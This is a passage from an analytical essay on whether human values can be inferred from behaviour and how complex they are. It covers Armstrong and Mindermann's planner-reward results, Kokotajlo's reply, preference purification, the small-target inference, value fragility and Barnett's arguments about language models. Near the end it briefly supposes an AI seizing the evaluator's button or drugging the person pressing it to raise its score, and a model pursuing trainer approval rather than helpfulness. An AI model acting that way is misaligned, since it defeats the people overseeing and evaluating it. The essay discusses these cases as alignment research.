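Together, these give K(first pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. The other two pairs need a slightly different wrapper, which checks whether an action is the one π would take, returns the matching reward, and adds a short loop that finds the action with the highest or lowest reward. None of the constants depends on the person.

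The length of these wrappers depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the result to languages in which the wrappers are short, including the usual ones.

Their other result is that even if simplicity led us to the right pair, a pair with exactly the opposite values would be about equally simple. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that changes the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. When −p is given the reward function −R, the two sign changes cancel, so (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). A fixed piece of code turns either pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most the length of that code.

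Suppose a person ranks outcomes from A, the best, to J, the worst, and always takes the second-best option available. From a menu of B, D and G, she takes D. We can describe her rule as "second best by this ranking" or as "second worst by the reversed ranking". The reversed ranking puts G first and B last, so its second worst is also D, and the two descriptions agree on every other menu. Each consists of a ranking and a short rule. But an assistant trying to give her what she values most would choose A if it believed the first description and J if it believed the second.

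Suppose we know that a person ranks ten options and follows one of four rules: choose the best, second best, second worst or worst option available. With 3,628,800 possible rankings for each rule, there are 14,515,200 possible pairs of rule and ranking, so identifying the right pair takes 23.8 bits. Her choices rule out all but two pairs. The remaining bit is the direction of the ranking, which we would have to learn from something other than her choices.

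The spelling of "worst" isn't evidence about what she wants, but it can affect which description of her seems more likely. In English, "second worst" is one letter longer than "second best", or 8 bits in the usual code. If every extra bit halves the probability of a description, the one with "second best" is 256 times as likely. Someone who liked J best and always took the second-worst option would make the same choices, and this calculation would give the reverse of her values.

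Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding a penalty for running time, but the first degenerate pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty doesn't remove it. The other two seem slower, because the planner has to run π once for every available action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can detect the wrapper and run π just once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the first pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the other two, whose planners are very simple. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but one degenerate pair could then cover half of the states and a different one the other half.

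### The conjecture about the right pair

The right pair could still be as short as the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity would be uninformative but not misleading. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about rationality, is considerably longer. They present this as a conjecture. They can't define "reasonable" formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

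Since a pair determines its policy, we can split its complexity roughly as follows:

K(reasonable pair) ≈ K(policy) + K(reasonable pair given the policy)

The conjecture is that the last term is large. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for it, but not all of them concern that term.

One argument is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy also has to specify what people would pay for chocolate after thinking of a high number. The complexity of the effect therefore makes K(policy) large, but we can't infer from it whether labelling the effect as a bias takes many more bits.

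The second argument is more relevant. People disagree about what is rational, so choosing a decomposition adds information about whoever is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is decent evidence that the policy alone doesn't determine the decomposition, but weaker evidence that specifying one takes a lot of extra information. If there were a million defensible decompositions, 20 bits would be enough to pick one.

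Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative rather than a proof. As evidence, it has the same weakness as the argument that human values must be complex because every short specification so far has failed.

The conjecture is false for the person who takes the second-best option. Describing her ranking and her rule takes about 25 bits, and we know of no shorter description of her policy. Given the policy, identifying the correct ranking and rule takes one more bit. The conjecture might still hold for real people, but only because of how their minds work, since the definitions allow cases like hers.

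### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the results about degenerate pairs but thinks the arguments for the conjecture fail. He considers the hypothesis that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate a person's policy. If so, the shortest program for each degenerate pair contains the intended pair, because a planner that always returns π must include a program for π, and the shortest one is "apply p to R". A search through programs in order of length would then find the intended pair before any of the degenerate ones, which is consistent with all the proofs.

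Kokotajlo argues that even a long pair can be the shortest way to produce a long policy. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he still suspects that simplicity is insufficient.

He also argues that the reasoning proves too much, because it could be applied to physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions. One degenerate alternative has empty initial conditions and a law stating that exactly these events happen. Another puts all the events into the initial conditions and has a law that does nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, by the same proof. Most people still think that simplicity and enough data could in principle lead us to the laws of physics.

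Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments they haven't run. The equivalent for humans is finding the policy, and splitting it into values and errors is an extra step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, but we would still have to decide how to split the policy. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions. To work out what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, we change the conditions and keep the laws. Under the degenerate law, changing the conditions would not change the outcome.

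A commenter pointed out a better difference between physics and this problem. We observe the laws of physics acting in a huge number of different situations, so we can test a proposed law on many inputs. A person's planner acts on one reward function, which we never see, and we can't give her different values and watch what her planner does with them. This seems to me a good reason to trust simplicity more in physics than in separating a person's values from her errors.

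The two also disagreed about what extra information the right pair contains. Armstrong pointed out that it can be used to work out how far each of her actions falls short of what is best for her. Under the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, since it is zero at every step under the first two and the same amount every time under the third. He compared the pairs to compressed files. If two files unpack to the same picture, but one also unpacks to a complicated second picture that is partly independent of the first, that file must be larger.

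Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If a short program can compute the second picture from the first, the second file needn't be much larger. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took the failure to find such a program as evidence that none exists.

He also explained why the split can feel easier than it is. Humans have a theory of mind, a built-in ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, that often lets us tell a mistake from a preference. Writing that ability as code is much harder. The right pair could have low complexity conditional on both the policy and a human theory of mind, but high complexity conditional on the policy alone. A program that had everyone's policy could predict what people would say about one another, and so in a sense consult their theory of mind, but someone would have to tell it that those are the statements to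 trust.

Another commenter argued that if N decompositions are about as complex as the right one, the chance that the right one is the simplest is only about 1/N. Kokotajlo objected that a search for simplicity doesn't pick at random. Adding a pointless twist to a theory makes it slightly longer, so we find the original first. That is a fair answer if people contain something like a planner and a reward function. The commenter would be "astonished" if they did, and Kokotajlo expects the simplest model of a person to have many parts, with arguments about which of them count as values. I think the disagreement depends mainly on whether people have that structure, which neither side's mathematics can settle.

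Kokotajlo suggested penalising programs for running time as well as length. Otherwise, a very short program might simulate a whole universe in which someone writes out the policy, and then read it off. A time penalty rules out such programs, and the intended pair might then rank first. Armstrong pointed to the proof that the degenerate pairs survive a time penalty, but that proof doesn't establish where the intended pair ranks, so this part of the dispute remained unresolved.

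The reversal result holds even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the shortest program for a policy applies a planner to a reward function. The reversed pair is still only a few lines longer, and may not be longer at all if the planner searches for the lowest value instead of the highest. Kokotajlo thought that this would make simplicity useless everywhere, since we can add a double negation to any theory. In physics, though, the two versions make the same predictions, so we can use either. The choice matters for an AI that has to maximise R or −R, because the two goals lead to different behaviour.

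For someone estimating the complexity of values, the dispute affects how to use an estimate for a policy. It is tempting to assume that values can't be more complex than the behaviour they help to produce. But what we can prove is:

K(R) ≤ K(policy) + K(pair given the policy) + c

If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, the middle term could be large, and the complexity of behaviour alone doesn't set an upper bound on the complexity of values. The reward function isn't necessarily long, though, because most of the extra bits could describe the planner.

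### Preferences as an interpretation

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. People's interpretations of one another tend to agree because they evolved similar mechanisms for empathy. A superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong about anything.

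Armstrong was answering a reader called Veedrac, who thought the mathematics left out something about physical people. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter objects larger or smaller numbers, and neither choice is much simpler, but some objects are still hotter than others. Likewise, being able to write R or −R doesn't show that there is no fact about what someone likes. Veedrac thinks an observer who fully understood conscious experience would know that suffering is bad for us.

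The analogy with temperature is a good one. We can tell which way a temperature scale runs by checking it against something else, such as the direction in which heat flows. Identifying suffering could supply the missing bit for values in the same way, but the observer would have to know that suffering counts against an outcome, and a record of choices doesn't include that.

### Assumptions about human error

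Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises *normative assumptions*. They compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. All researchers who infer rewards from behaviour make such assumptions, though they don't always say so.

The usual assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at it separately and ended up with much the same mathematics. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward, with random shocks that make their choices look probabilistic to an observer. This can work well in practice. Researchers at Google fitted a 360-million-parameter model of people's route preferences to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by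 16% to 24%.

The assumption also settles the direction of values, as we can see from the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. Add a number k for how rational the rater is:

chance that a person prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(k(r(z) − r(y))))

If we change the sign of both k and r, every prediction stays the same. Developers who take k to be positive are assuming that people choose the better response more often than not. They can't infer this from the data, though few people would dispute it.

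The assumption does badly when errors are systematic. Suppose we model the person who always chooses the second-best option by assuming that her chance of taking an option rises with its reward. She never takes her favourite, A, although it appears in 511 menus, so the best fit puts A at the bottom of her ranking. More data would only increase the probability that the model assigns to this wrong ranking.

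According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if people don't follow the assumed decision model, the reward that the model implies is still well defined but may not be their own. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild departures from the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their analysis covers the common models of behaviour, including perfect rationality and rationality with noise.

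Assuming that the errors are harmless makes a guarantee possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains everything the person does. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, or who is noisier than the model expects, since twice the assumed randomness looks like rewards half as large, and rescaling rewards doesn't change the person's values. Under this assumption, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. That is useful for training a robot, but it doesn't separate values from errors, because the guarantee allows the robot to be as mistaken as the person was. The assumption also fails for someone who always takes the second-best option, because no reward function close to her true one explains that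 behaviour.

#### Modelling particular biases

We could instead build the mistakes we expect into the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes specifying these mistakes by hand from learning the planner from data. Recent papers add more detail about how people choose. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) accounts for people whose foresight depends on their situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, since someone still learning will make choices she later abandons.

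*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to the human feedback that trains language models. It argues against using a single value of k for all judgments and instead varies k to allow for bias. When two responses start with equal rewards, a judgment with k = 0.1 pushes their rewards apart a tenth as strongly as one with k = 1, and a judgment with k = 0 has no effect. The method improved reward learning even when bias was detected imperfectly, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a bias. The paper also asks what it means to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one she expressed.

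A reward model learns the bias in its raters' judgments unless it is corrected. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters tend to favour answers that agree with the views in a prompt, the model can learn that agreement is good, even when its training data include both sides of an issue.

Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. So deciding whose answers to count can change the values we infer.

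#### Asking people, or looking inside them

A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument suggested using what people say about their own mistakes, by requiring the right pair to fit statements such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour, and that we need an assumption to treat what someone says as true. Without that assumption, a degenerate pair can explain the statement as just another action that the policy takes.

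Honesty is a small assumption, though. If the person who takes the second-best option tells us that she likes A more than J, and we believe her, we have the missing bit. The harder problem is that people's judgments of themselves are unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values.

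We could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

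One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call, but only the first Alice is playing for money. We can therefore distinguish a pair from its reversal by looking inside the agent, even when a single action isn't enough. But we have to know which variable stands for the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a real brain. Brain data would shorten the description of someone's values only if we also had a way to interpret the data.

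### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Economists have a similar debate about public policy. They traditionally judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if people's choices are inconsistent. Many behavioural economists therefore try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

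Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that separating values from errors in this way treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the shell is the planner and the inner agent supplies the reward function. The objection is more basic than the difficulty of finding the right planner and reward function, because Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no general reason to think that a right pair exists.

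In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who were offered a choice between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the two figures look inconsistent. But that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. If one of them is right, a single bit would record which. Doing the same for 100 independent effects of this kind would take 100 bits. That is far less than it would take to describe the effects themselves, but we would not get any of those bits from people's choices.

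Another example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. Infante and colleagues ask what he would do if he had perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit him. He might still find that neither consideration outweighs the other, and taking the more prominent option would then involve no error of reasoning. On this view, Joe's preference ordering is incomplete, and he has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to discover.

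Infante and colleagues also criticise a method that models how people distort probabilities and treats the distortion as a mistake. Someone who makes Allais's choices behaves as if she misjudged the chances. But the experimenter has told her the chances, and she would presumably say 1% if asked how likely a 1% outcome was. So there may be no false belief to correct. A doctor who has to choose for a patient could still use the method to make the patient's answers fit expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues accept this use, which they call regularising the data, if the doctor doesn't claim to have found the patient's real preferences.

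Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a mistake without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets, and he would be better off with the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been unable to afford the cake in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having the fruit instead. His answer to which of these is his true self may also depend on where we ask him.

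I think Hausman is right about some cases. Even Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake. Their argument is strongest when two things a person really values conflict, and much of what people mean by human values involves such conflicts.

We can also define purified preferences without assuming an inner agent or hidden reasoning, as the preferences a person would have if we made her attitudes consistent while changing them as little as possible. However, the smallest change may not be unique. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences restores consistency. This gives three different rankings, all equally close to her original preferences, and choosing between them takes about 1.6 more bits.

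Economists and philosophers still disagree about how much of the approach to give up. Abrahamson (2024) argues that the critique doesn't justify abandoning true preferences altogether. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, defends the view that people's thoughts about what matters in life may depend on context just as their choices do. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that the standard theory models people as having precise attitudes when these are often fuzzy. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches differ in the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some require that a person's real preferences don't depend on context, while others defer to the consumer's own choices. These axioms play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

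A more cautious option is a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which keeps only the preferences that hold in every context. Thoma (2021) argues that it can withstand Sugden's criticism if we rethink its foundations. Suppose A and B are someone's top two outcomes and she takes whichever the menu lists first. The framework leaves that pair unranked and keeps the rest of her ranking, which takes 20.8 bits instead of 21.8, and we don't have to decide whether her habit is a mistake. But the framework still treats consistent choices as preferences. A person who always takes the second best will take J over A however the menu presents them, so under this framework she prefers J.

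## Checking an argument that relies on an estimate

People who quote a figure for the complexity of human values usually use it as a premise in an argument about AI. The most common argument, which we can call the *small-target inference*, has two premises: human values take K bits to describe, and an AI gets its goals from a process that produces any particular K-bit goal with probability of about 2^−K. If both are true and K is 10,000, the AI has practically no chance of ending up with human values unless somebody steers the process towards them.

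The formula comes from imagining a computer that runs a random program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. If no program is the beginning of another, a particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^−K. Longer programs with the same output raise the total probability of that output by at most a constant factor. The result is a *simplicity prior*, a distribution that favours goals with short descriptions.

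Like K, this prior depends on the choice of language or universal machine (a computer that can run any program), and no program can compute it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes both problems. Neth notes that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but that doesn't determine the odds of a single draw. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that the choice of machine can make the probability of a given goal as large or as small as we like. For example, human values would have a probability of at least a half on a machine with a one-bit command for them.

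So the inference needs evidence that training an AI resembles a draw on some ordinary machine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains in his report *Scheming AIs* that discussions of simplicity in this area are often too vague about what the word means.

The argument does not depend much on the exact value of K. A goal of only 100 bits has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being hit by luck, so we would be very unlikely to hit human values that way even if they were fairly simple. Yudkowsky has suggested that human values might take a few tens of thousands of bits to specify, and that any figure between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem.

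The size of K matters if training can supply some of the bits. If developers can fix 9,990 of 10,000 bits and the other 10 are left to chance, the probability of hitting the target is 1 in 1,024. If the target were a million bits, fixing 9,990 of them would leave 990,010 to chance, and the probability would still be negligible.

### What the AI's goal has to match

If we draw an AI's goal at random in the ten-outcome world, with every possible goal equally likely, the chance that it matches a person's values depends on how much of those values it has to match.

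| What has to match | Possibilities | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function at 8-bit precision | 1.7 × 10^21 | 2^−70.5 |
| Full ranking | 3,628,800 | 2^−21.8 |
| Best three outcomes, in order | 720 | 2^−9.5 |
| Best two outcomes, in order | 90 | 2^−6.5 |
| Best outcome | 10 | 2^−3.3 |

An AI that can bring about any of the ten outcomes with certainty will choose the one it ranks highest. If the person likes A best, the AI will do what she wants under any of the 362,880 rankings that put A first. That is one in ten of the possible rankings, even though the chance of matching her whole ranking at random is less than one in three million.

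More of the ranking matters if the AI's options are limited. If any one outcome might be impossible, the AI also needs the right second choice. If any two might be impossible, it needs the right third choice as well, and so on. If it may have to choose between gambles, the spacing of its utilities matters too. But it needs the full utility function only if it might face every possible choice. In a single choice between B and a coin toss between A and C, a random utility function agrees with hers about half the time.

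Values can be very complex without acceptable outcomes being very rare. Specifying a ranking of a million outcomes takes up to 18.5 million bits, but if one outcome in a thousand is acceptable to the person, a random ranking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting an acceptable one on top. Someone defending the small-target inference can reply that acceptable futures are far rarer than that among all the possible arrangements of matter. This is very plausible, but it is a claim about the share of futures that are acceptable, which an estimate of K(V) doesn't give us.

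We also have to count every goal that would serve equally well, including different ways of writing the same goal. The ten-state world had about 2^232 reward tables after we removed shaping and scale, but only 2^20 policies. The chance of drawing one particular table is therefore about 2^−232, while the chance of drawing any table that leads to a given policy is 2^−20 on average across policies.

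Under a simplicity prior, with the environment supplied and unlimited computing time, the chance of drawing a reward function that leads to the right behaviour is, up to a constant factor:

2^−K(best policy given the environment)

This holds because short programs can convert reward functions into policies and back, as we saw earlier. The exponent therefore depends on what the person's values recommend in this environment, which may take far fewer bits to describe than the values themselves. For example, the exponent is small for a diner who has opinions about every dish in a restaurant but always orders the same one.

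#### Drawing a policy instead of a goal

The odds change again if the random draw is over policies. If we pick one of the ten goal states at random and build an agent that heads for it, each goal has a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen, and the agent always pursues its goal competently. If we instead fill in the agent's 20-bit policy table at random, the chance that it follows the best policy for any of the ten goals is at most 10 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 105,000. Nearly all the other policies would look erratic.

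This matters because training adjusts a network's behaviour rather than picking a goal from a list. A random draw over policies doesn't predict an AI that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. To predict that, we have to add that training selects for competence and explain why the remaining competent policies would tend to pursue goals with short descriptions. The answer could be different if computing time is limited and the goal is something like winning at chess, which is short to state but seems to need a long policy.

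### A checklist

Before accepting an argument that uses an estimate of complexity, we can check five things:

1. *The object.* The premise and the conclusion should be about the same object. A long ranking doesn't imply that its top outcome is hard to hit.
2. *The free information.* If the estimate starts from nothing, the AI in the conclusion should also start from nothing. An AI that has read a library needs fewer extra bits.
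3. *The computing limit.* A short program that takes trillions of years to run doesn't help an engineer who needs an answer this week.
4. *The errors.* A description of behaviour includes mistakes and habits. A description of values should leave them out, which requires an assumption about which are which.
5. *The tolerance.* A rough match may be far easier to reach than an exact one, so the argument should specify how close is close enough and how hard the AI will optimise.

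If an argument fails one of these checks, we can often repair it by changing the premise, although the repaired version may need evidence that nobody has yet.

### Losing 50 bytes out of 1,000

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is mainly about tolerance for error. He imagines an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. The missing 50 bytes might be the requirement that somebody is conscious to experience the happiness, in which case the AI could fill the universe with things that have no value.

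The example is possible, but we can't infer how bad the result will be from the number of missing bytes. Suppose an AI has the person's ranking from A (best) to J (worst), except that two outcomes have swapped places. Recording which of the 45 possible swaps occurred takes 5.5 bits, whichever it was. If the AI can reach every outcome, it still brings about A in 36 of the cases, because A stays on top. In eight others it brings about one of the outcomes from B to I, and in the remaining case it brings about J.

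Cross and colleagues prove several results about how small an error in an AI's values can lead to disaster. They call an AI's values *catastrophic* if pursuing them with ever more power drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever method of optimisation the AI uses. In a finite world where people don't rate any outcome as perfect, one wrong rating can make an AI's values catastrophic. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. The AI agrees with people about three settings, but gives the highest rating to the one that makes the trains crash.

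The more outcomes people rate as perfect, the more ratings an AI must get wrong before its values become catastrophic. If people rate three outcomes as perfect and at least two others differently from each other, it takes four wrong ratings, because the AI has to underrate all three perfect outcomes and overrate the worst one. A continuous world offers no such protection. However closely the AI's values have to agree with people's, they can still contain a spike at the worst possible state that is too narrow for a test on random samples to rule out.

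These theorems show what can happen but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely it is. We can roughly estimate the likelihood by assuming the errors are random. Suppose people rate the best of our ten outcomes at 0.9, and the AI replaces its rating of one random outcome with a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that it re-rates the worst outcome above 0.9 is only 1 in 100.

With a million outcomes, the same kind of error is much more dangerous. If one rating in a thousand is random, the AI has 1,000 wrong ratings, about 100 of which are above 0.9. Its highest-rated outcome is almost certainly one it has misjudged, so an AI whose ratings are 99.9% correct would do no better than picking at random. This supports Yudkowsky, but only if the errors are unrelated to one another and the AI searches every outcome for the highest rating.

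Relaxing the second condition reduces the danger. Cross and colleagues recommend considering *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best-rated share of their options. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses among 10,000 outcomes. At most 1,000 of those are wrongly rated, so it picks a wrongly rated outcome at most a tenth of the time.

Another good reply is based on how real values are organised. Yudkowsky has said that if you dial 90% of a phone number correctly, you won't reach somebody 90% similar to your friend. The LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* answers that most knowledge isn't like a phone number. A doctor who believes strychnine cures colds is dangerous, but most of a medical textbook covers less important details and rare cases. According to the post, human values probably have a similar structure, with a fairly small core of essentials, so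 getting 99.9% of them right might be good enough.

However, the post accepts that essentials make up a larger share in fields such as security, where an intelligent opponent looks for mistakes. A strong optimiser can have a similar effect without hostile intent, because its search favours outcomes that it has overrated. This can happen even when no value is missing. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a restaurant's AI optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weights them differently from the owners. Its best plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the toy model with 100 respects, one wrong weight would be an error of at most 8 bits.

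An AI that cares about everything people care about will aim for outcomes where it can't improve one of those things without making another worse. The worst case is whichever of these outcomes people like least, and that depends on the available options, not on the length of the definition.

### The genome as an upper limit

The genome argument is meant to cap the complexity of human values. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so we can write it in about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. If the genome builds the brain and the brain contains a person's values, those values seemingly can't take more bits than the genome.

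*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that a powerful enough computer could simulate whole societies and study what people value, given the genomes of humans and some crops, basic biochemistry and data about the Earth's climate. The post suggests that the true complexity of human values might be a tenth or a hundredth of the size of the genome, because much of our DNA probably has little effect on values. It limits the claim to what remains when we set aside history and social context.

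That limitation is important. The genome encodes a developmental process, which takes in experience and culture and produces an adult with particular values. The bound for the adult is:

K(V) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment and experience) + K(method of reading off values) + c

We need the second term because identical twins have almost exactly the same genome, but one may become a monk and the other a stockbroker.

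We can estimate part of what experience adds. Suppose a person hears 15,000 words a day for 20 years, and each word takes 10 bits after compression. That comes to about 1.1 billion bits, which would raise the bound from 6.2 billion to 7.3 billion. Sights and other sensations would add far more. Most of this information probably has no effect on her values, so the bound would be very loose, but we can't lower it without knowing which experiences affected them.

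The third term brings back the problem of separating values from errors, because nothing in the genome or the simulation indicates which of a person's habits are mistakes.

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome can't easily attach a value directly to a concept such as friendship, because the brain learns the concept after the genome is fixed. It concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, such as the brain's learning systems and their settings, and that values form through learning. If so, experience matters a great deal, and the developmental process may be much simpler than the genome's length suggests. But a simple learning process can still produce complicated values from complicated experiences, just as a short training program can produce a large language model from a large collection of text.

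The best defence of the genome argument is to change what it takes for granted. If an AI already has a detailed record of human culture, we can move that record to the other side:

K(V given the record) ≤ K(genome) + K(remaining experience) + K(method of reading off values) + c

A reader of *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argued that the complexity of values relative to a snapshot of the internet is much lower than their absolute complexity, and more relevant to an AI whose goals come from such data.

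The computing limit prevents anyone from simulating a society from its DNA, so the post separately estimates how much information a slightly superhuman AI would need in a form it could use. The low estimate, about 100 megabytes, comes from how much a good parent or zookeeper has to learn. The high estimate, up to a terabyte with illustrations, comes from imagining a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology. The top of this range is more than a thousand times the size of the genome, but the two sizes are consistent because a description that is fast to use can be much longer than the shortest one.

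An estimate of the complexity of human values based on medical textbooks mostly measures the knowledge needed to look after people. For example, it is a fact about the human body that strychnine is poisonous, and an AI could know this without caring whether anyone dies. Information about what people want, and how much of one thing they would give up for another, could be a small part of what the estimate measures.

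Even if we accept the cap, it doesn't show that human values are simple enough to hit by chance. Nearly every estimate that a believer in complex values might propose falls below the limit of 6.2 billion bits. The cap mainly rules out the idea that our inborn nature is too complicated ever to write down.

### Language models that understand values

Language models seem to have already learned a great deal about human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as evidence that one part of alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. Barnett calls this part the *value identification problem*. A solution would be a function that we can use in practice to tell how good any outcome is.

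Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to this. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions in a form people could read, so its knowledge wasn't hidden inside the network. He thought a later model that could also process images might rate outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He claimed that specifying a good value function and getting an AI to pursue it had both looked difficult, and that the first task now looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand them.

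Yudkowsky disagrees about what the complexity of value was supposed to show. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he says the essay is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict or understand. In the discussion below the essay, he added that even a perfect device for evaluating outcomes wouldn't reduce the amount of information that has to get into the AI's preferences.

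In the ten-outcome world, for example, suppose an AI has a perfect copy of a person's ranking and can answer any question about it, but its own goal is to bring about J. The ranking takes 21.8 bits to specify and the goal takes 3.3. We could test the AI's knowledge of the ranking on all 45 pairs of outcomes without learning anything about its goal.

Barnett replies that the copy makes the right goal much easier to specify. We no longer have to write out the ranking, because "do what the ranking puts first" is enough. In our notation, K(V) may be large, but K(V given the model) is small. This is a serious objection to the small-target inference. If an AI trained on human text forms its goals after it has learned what people value, the right goal may take little additional information to specify.

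A short description isn't necessarily a likely one. The probability 2^−K(V given the model) applies only if the process that forms the AI's goals can refer to the model's knowledge of human values as easily as a programmer can call a function, and nobody has shown that training works like this. Even if it does, "do what the ranking puts last" is about as short as "do what the ranking puts first", so something about the training has to favour the second. Rewarding good behaviour presumably does, but that is evidence about training, not about the length of the description.

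Yudkowsky also doubts that we can simply connect an evaluator to an AI. The evaluator has to exist in the physical world. If it is a person who presses a button, the AI may find that it can get a higher score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett is more optimistic about supervision. He argues that judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one, which the experiments with reward models suggested is true for summaries, and that people can use other AI tools to help them check answers.

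The argument also depends on how accurate the evaluator has to be. Barnett describes the value identification problem as specifying a function that an AI can safely optimise, but his evidence comes from ordinary questions and instructions. An evaluator could do very well on those and still be unsafe to maximise, as in the world of a million outcomes where 99.9% of the ratings were correct. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's essay only required the judgments a person would make, so it would be unfair to demand more of a language model now. That is a reasonable point about the history of the debate, but it doesn't make the evaluator safer, since a person's own snap judgments might also be unsafe to maximise.

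A year later, Barnett wrote that his wording had been careless and restated his main idea. He said that people who worried about AI around 2015 often imagined a system that would rigidly follow a flawed goal, but current language models usually do what their users mean, even when the instructions are incomplete. This version is stronger because it relies on the models' behaviour instead of their opinions, and behaviour is at least partly a product of whatever drives the model's actions.

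But it also changes the object being measured from a value function to a policy, and many goals can lead to the same policy in the situations tested so far. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get its trainers' approval may both answer a question well. To tell them apart, we would have to find a situation where the two goals lead to different actions, or learn to identify the goal inside the network.
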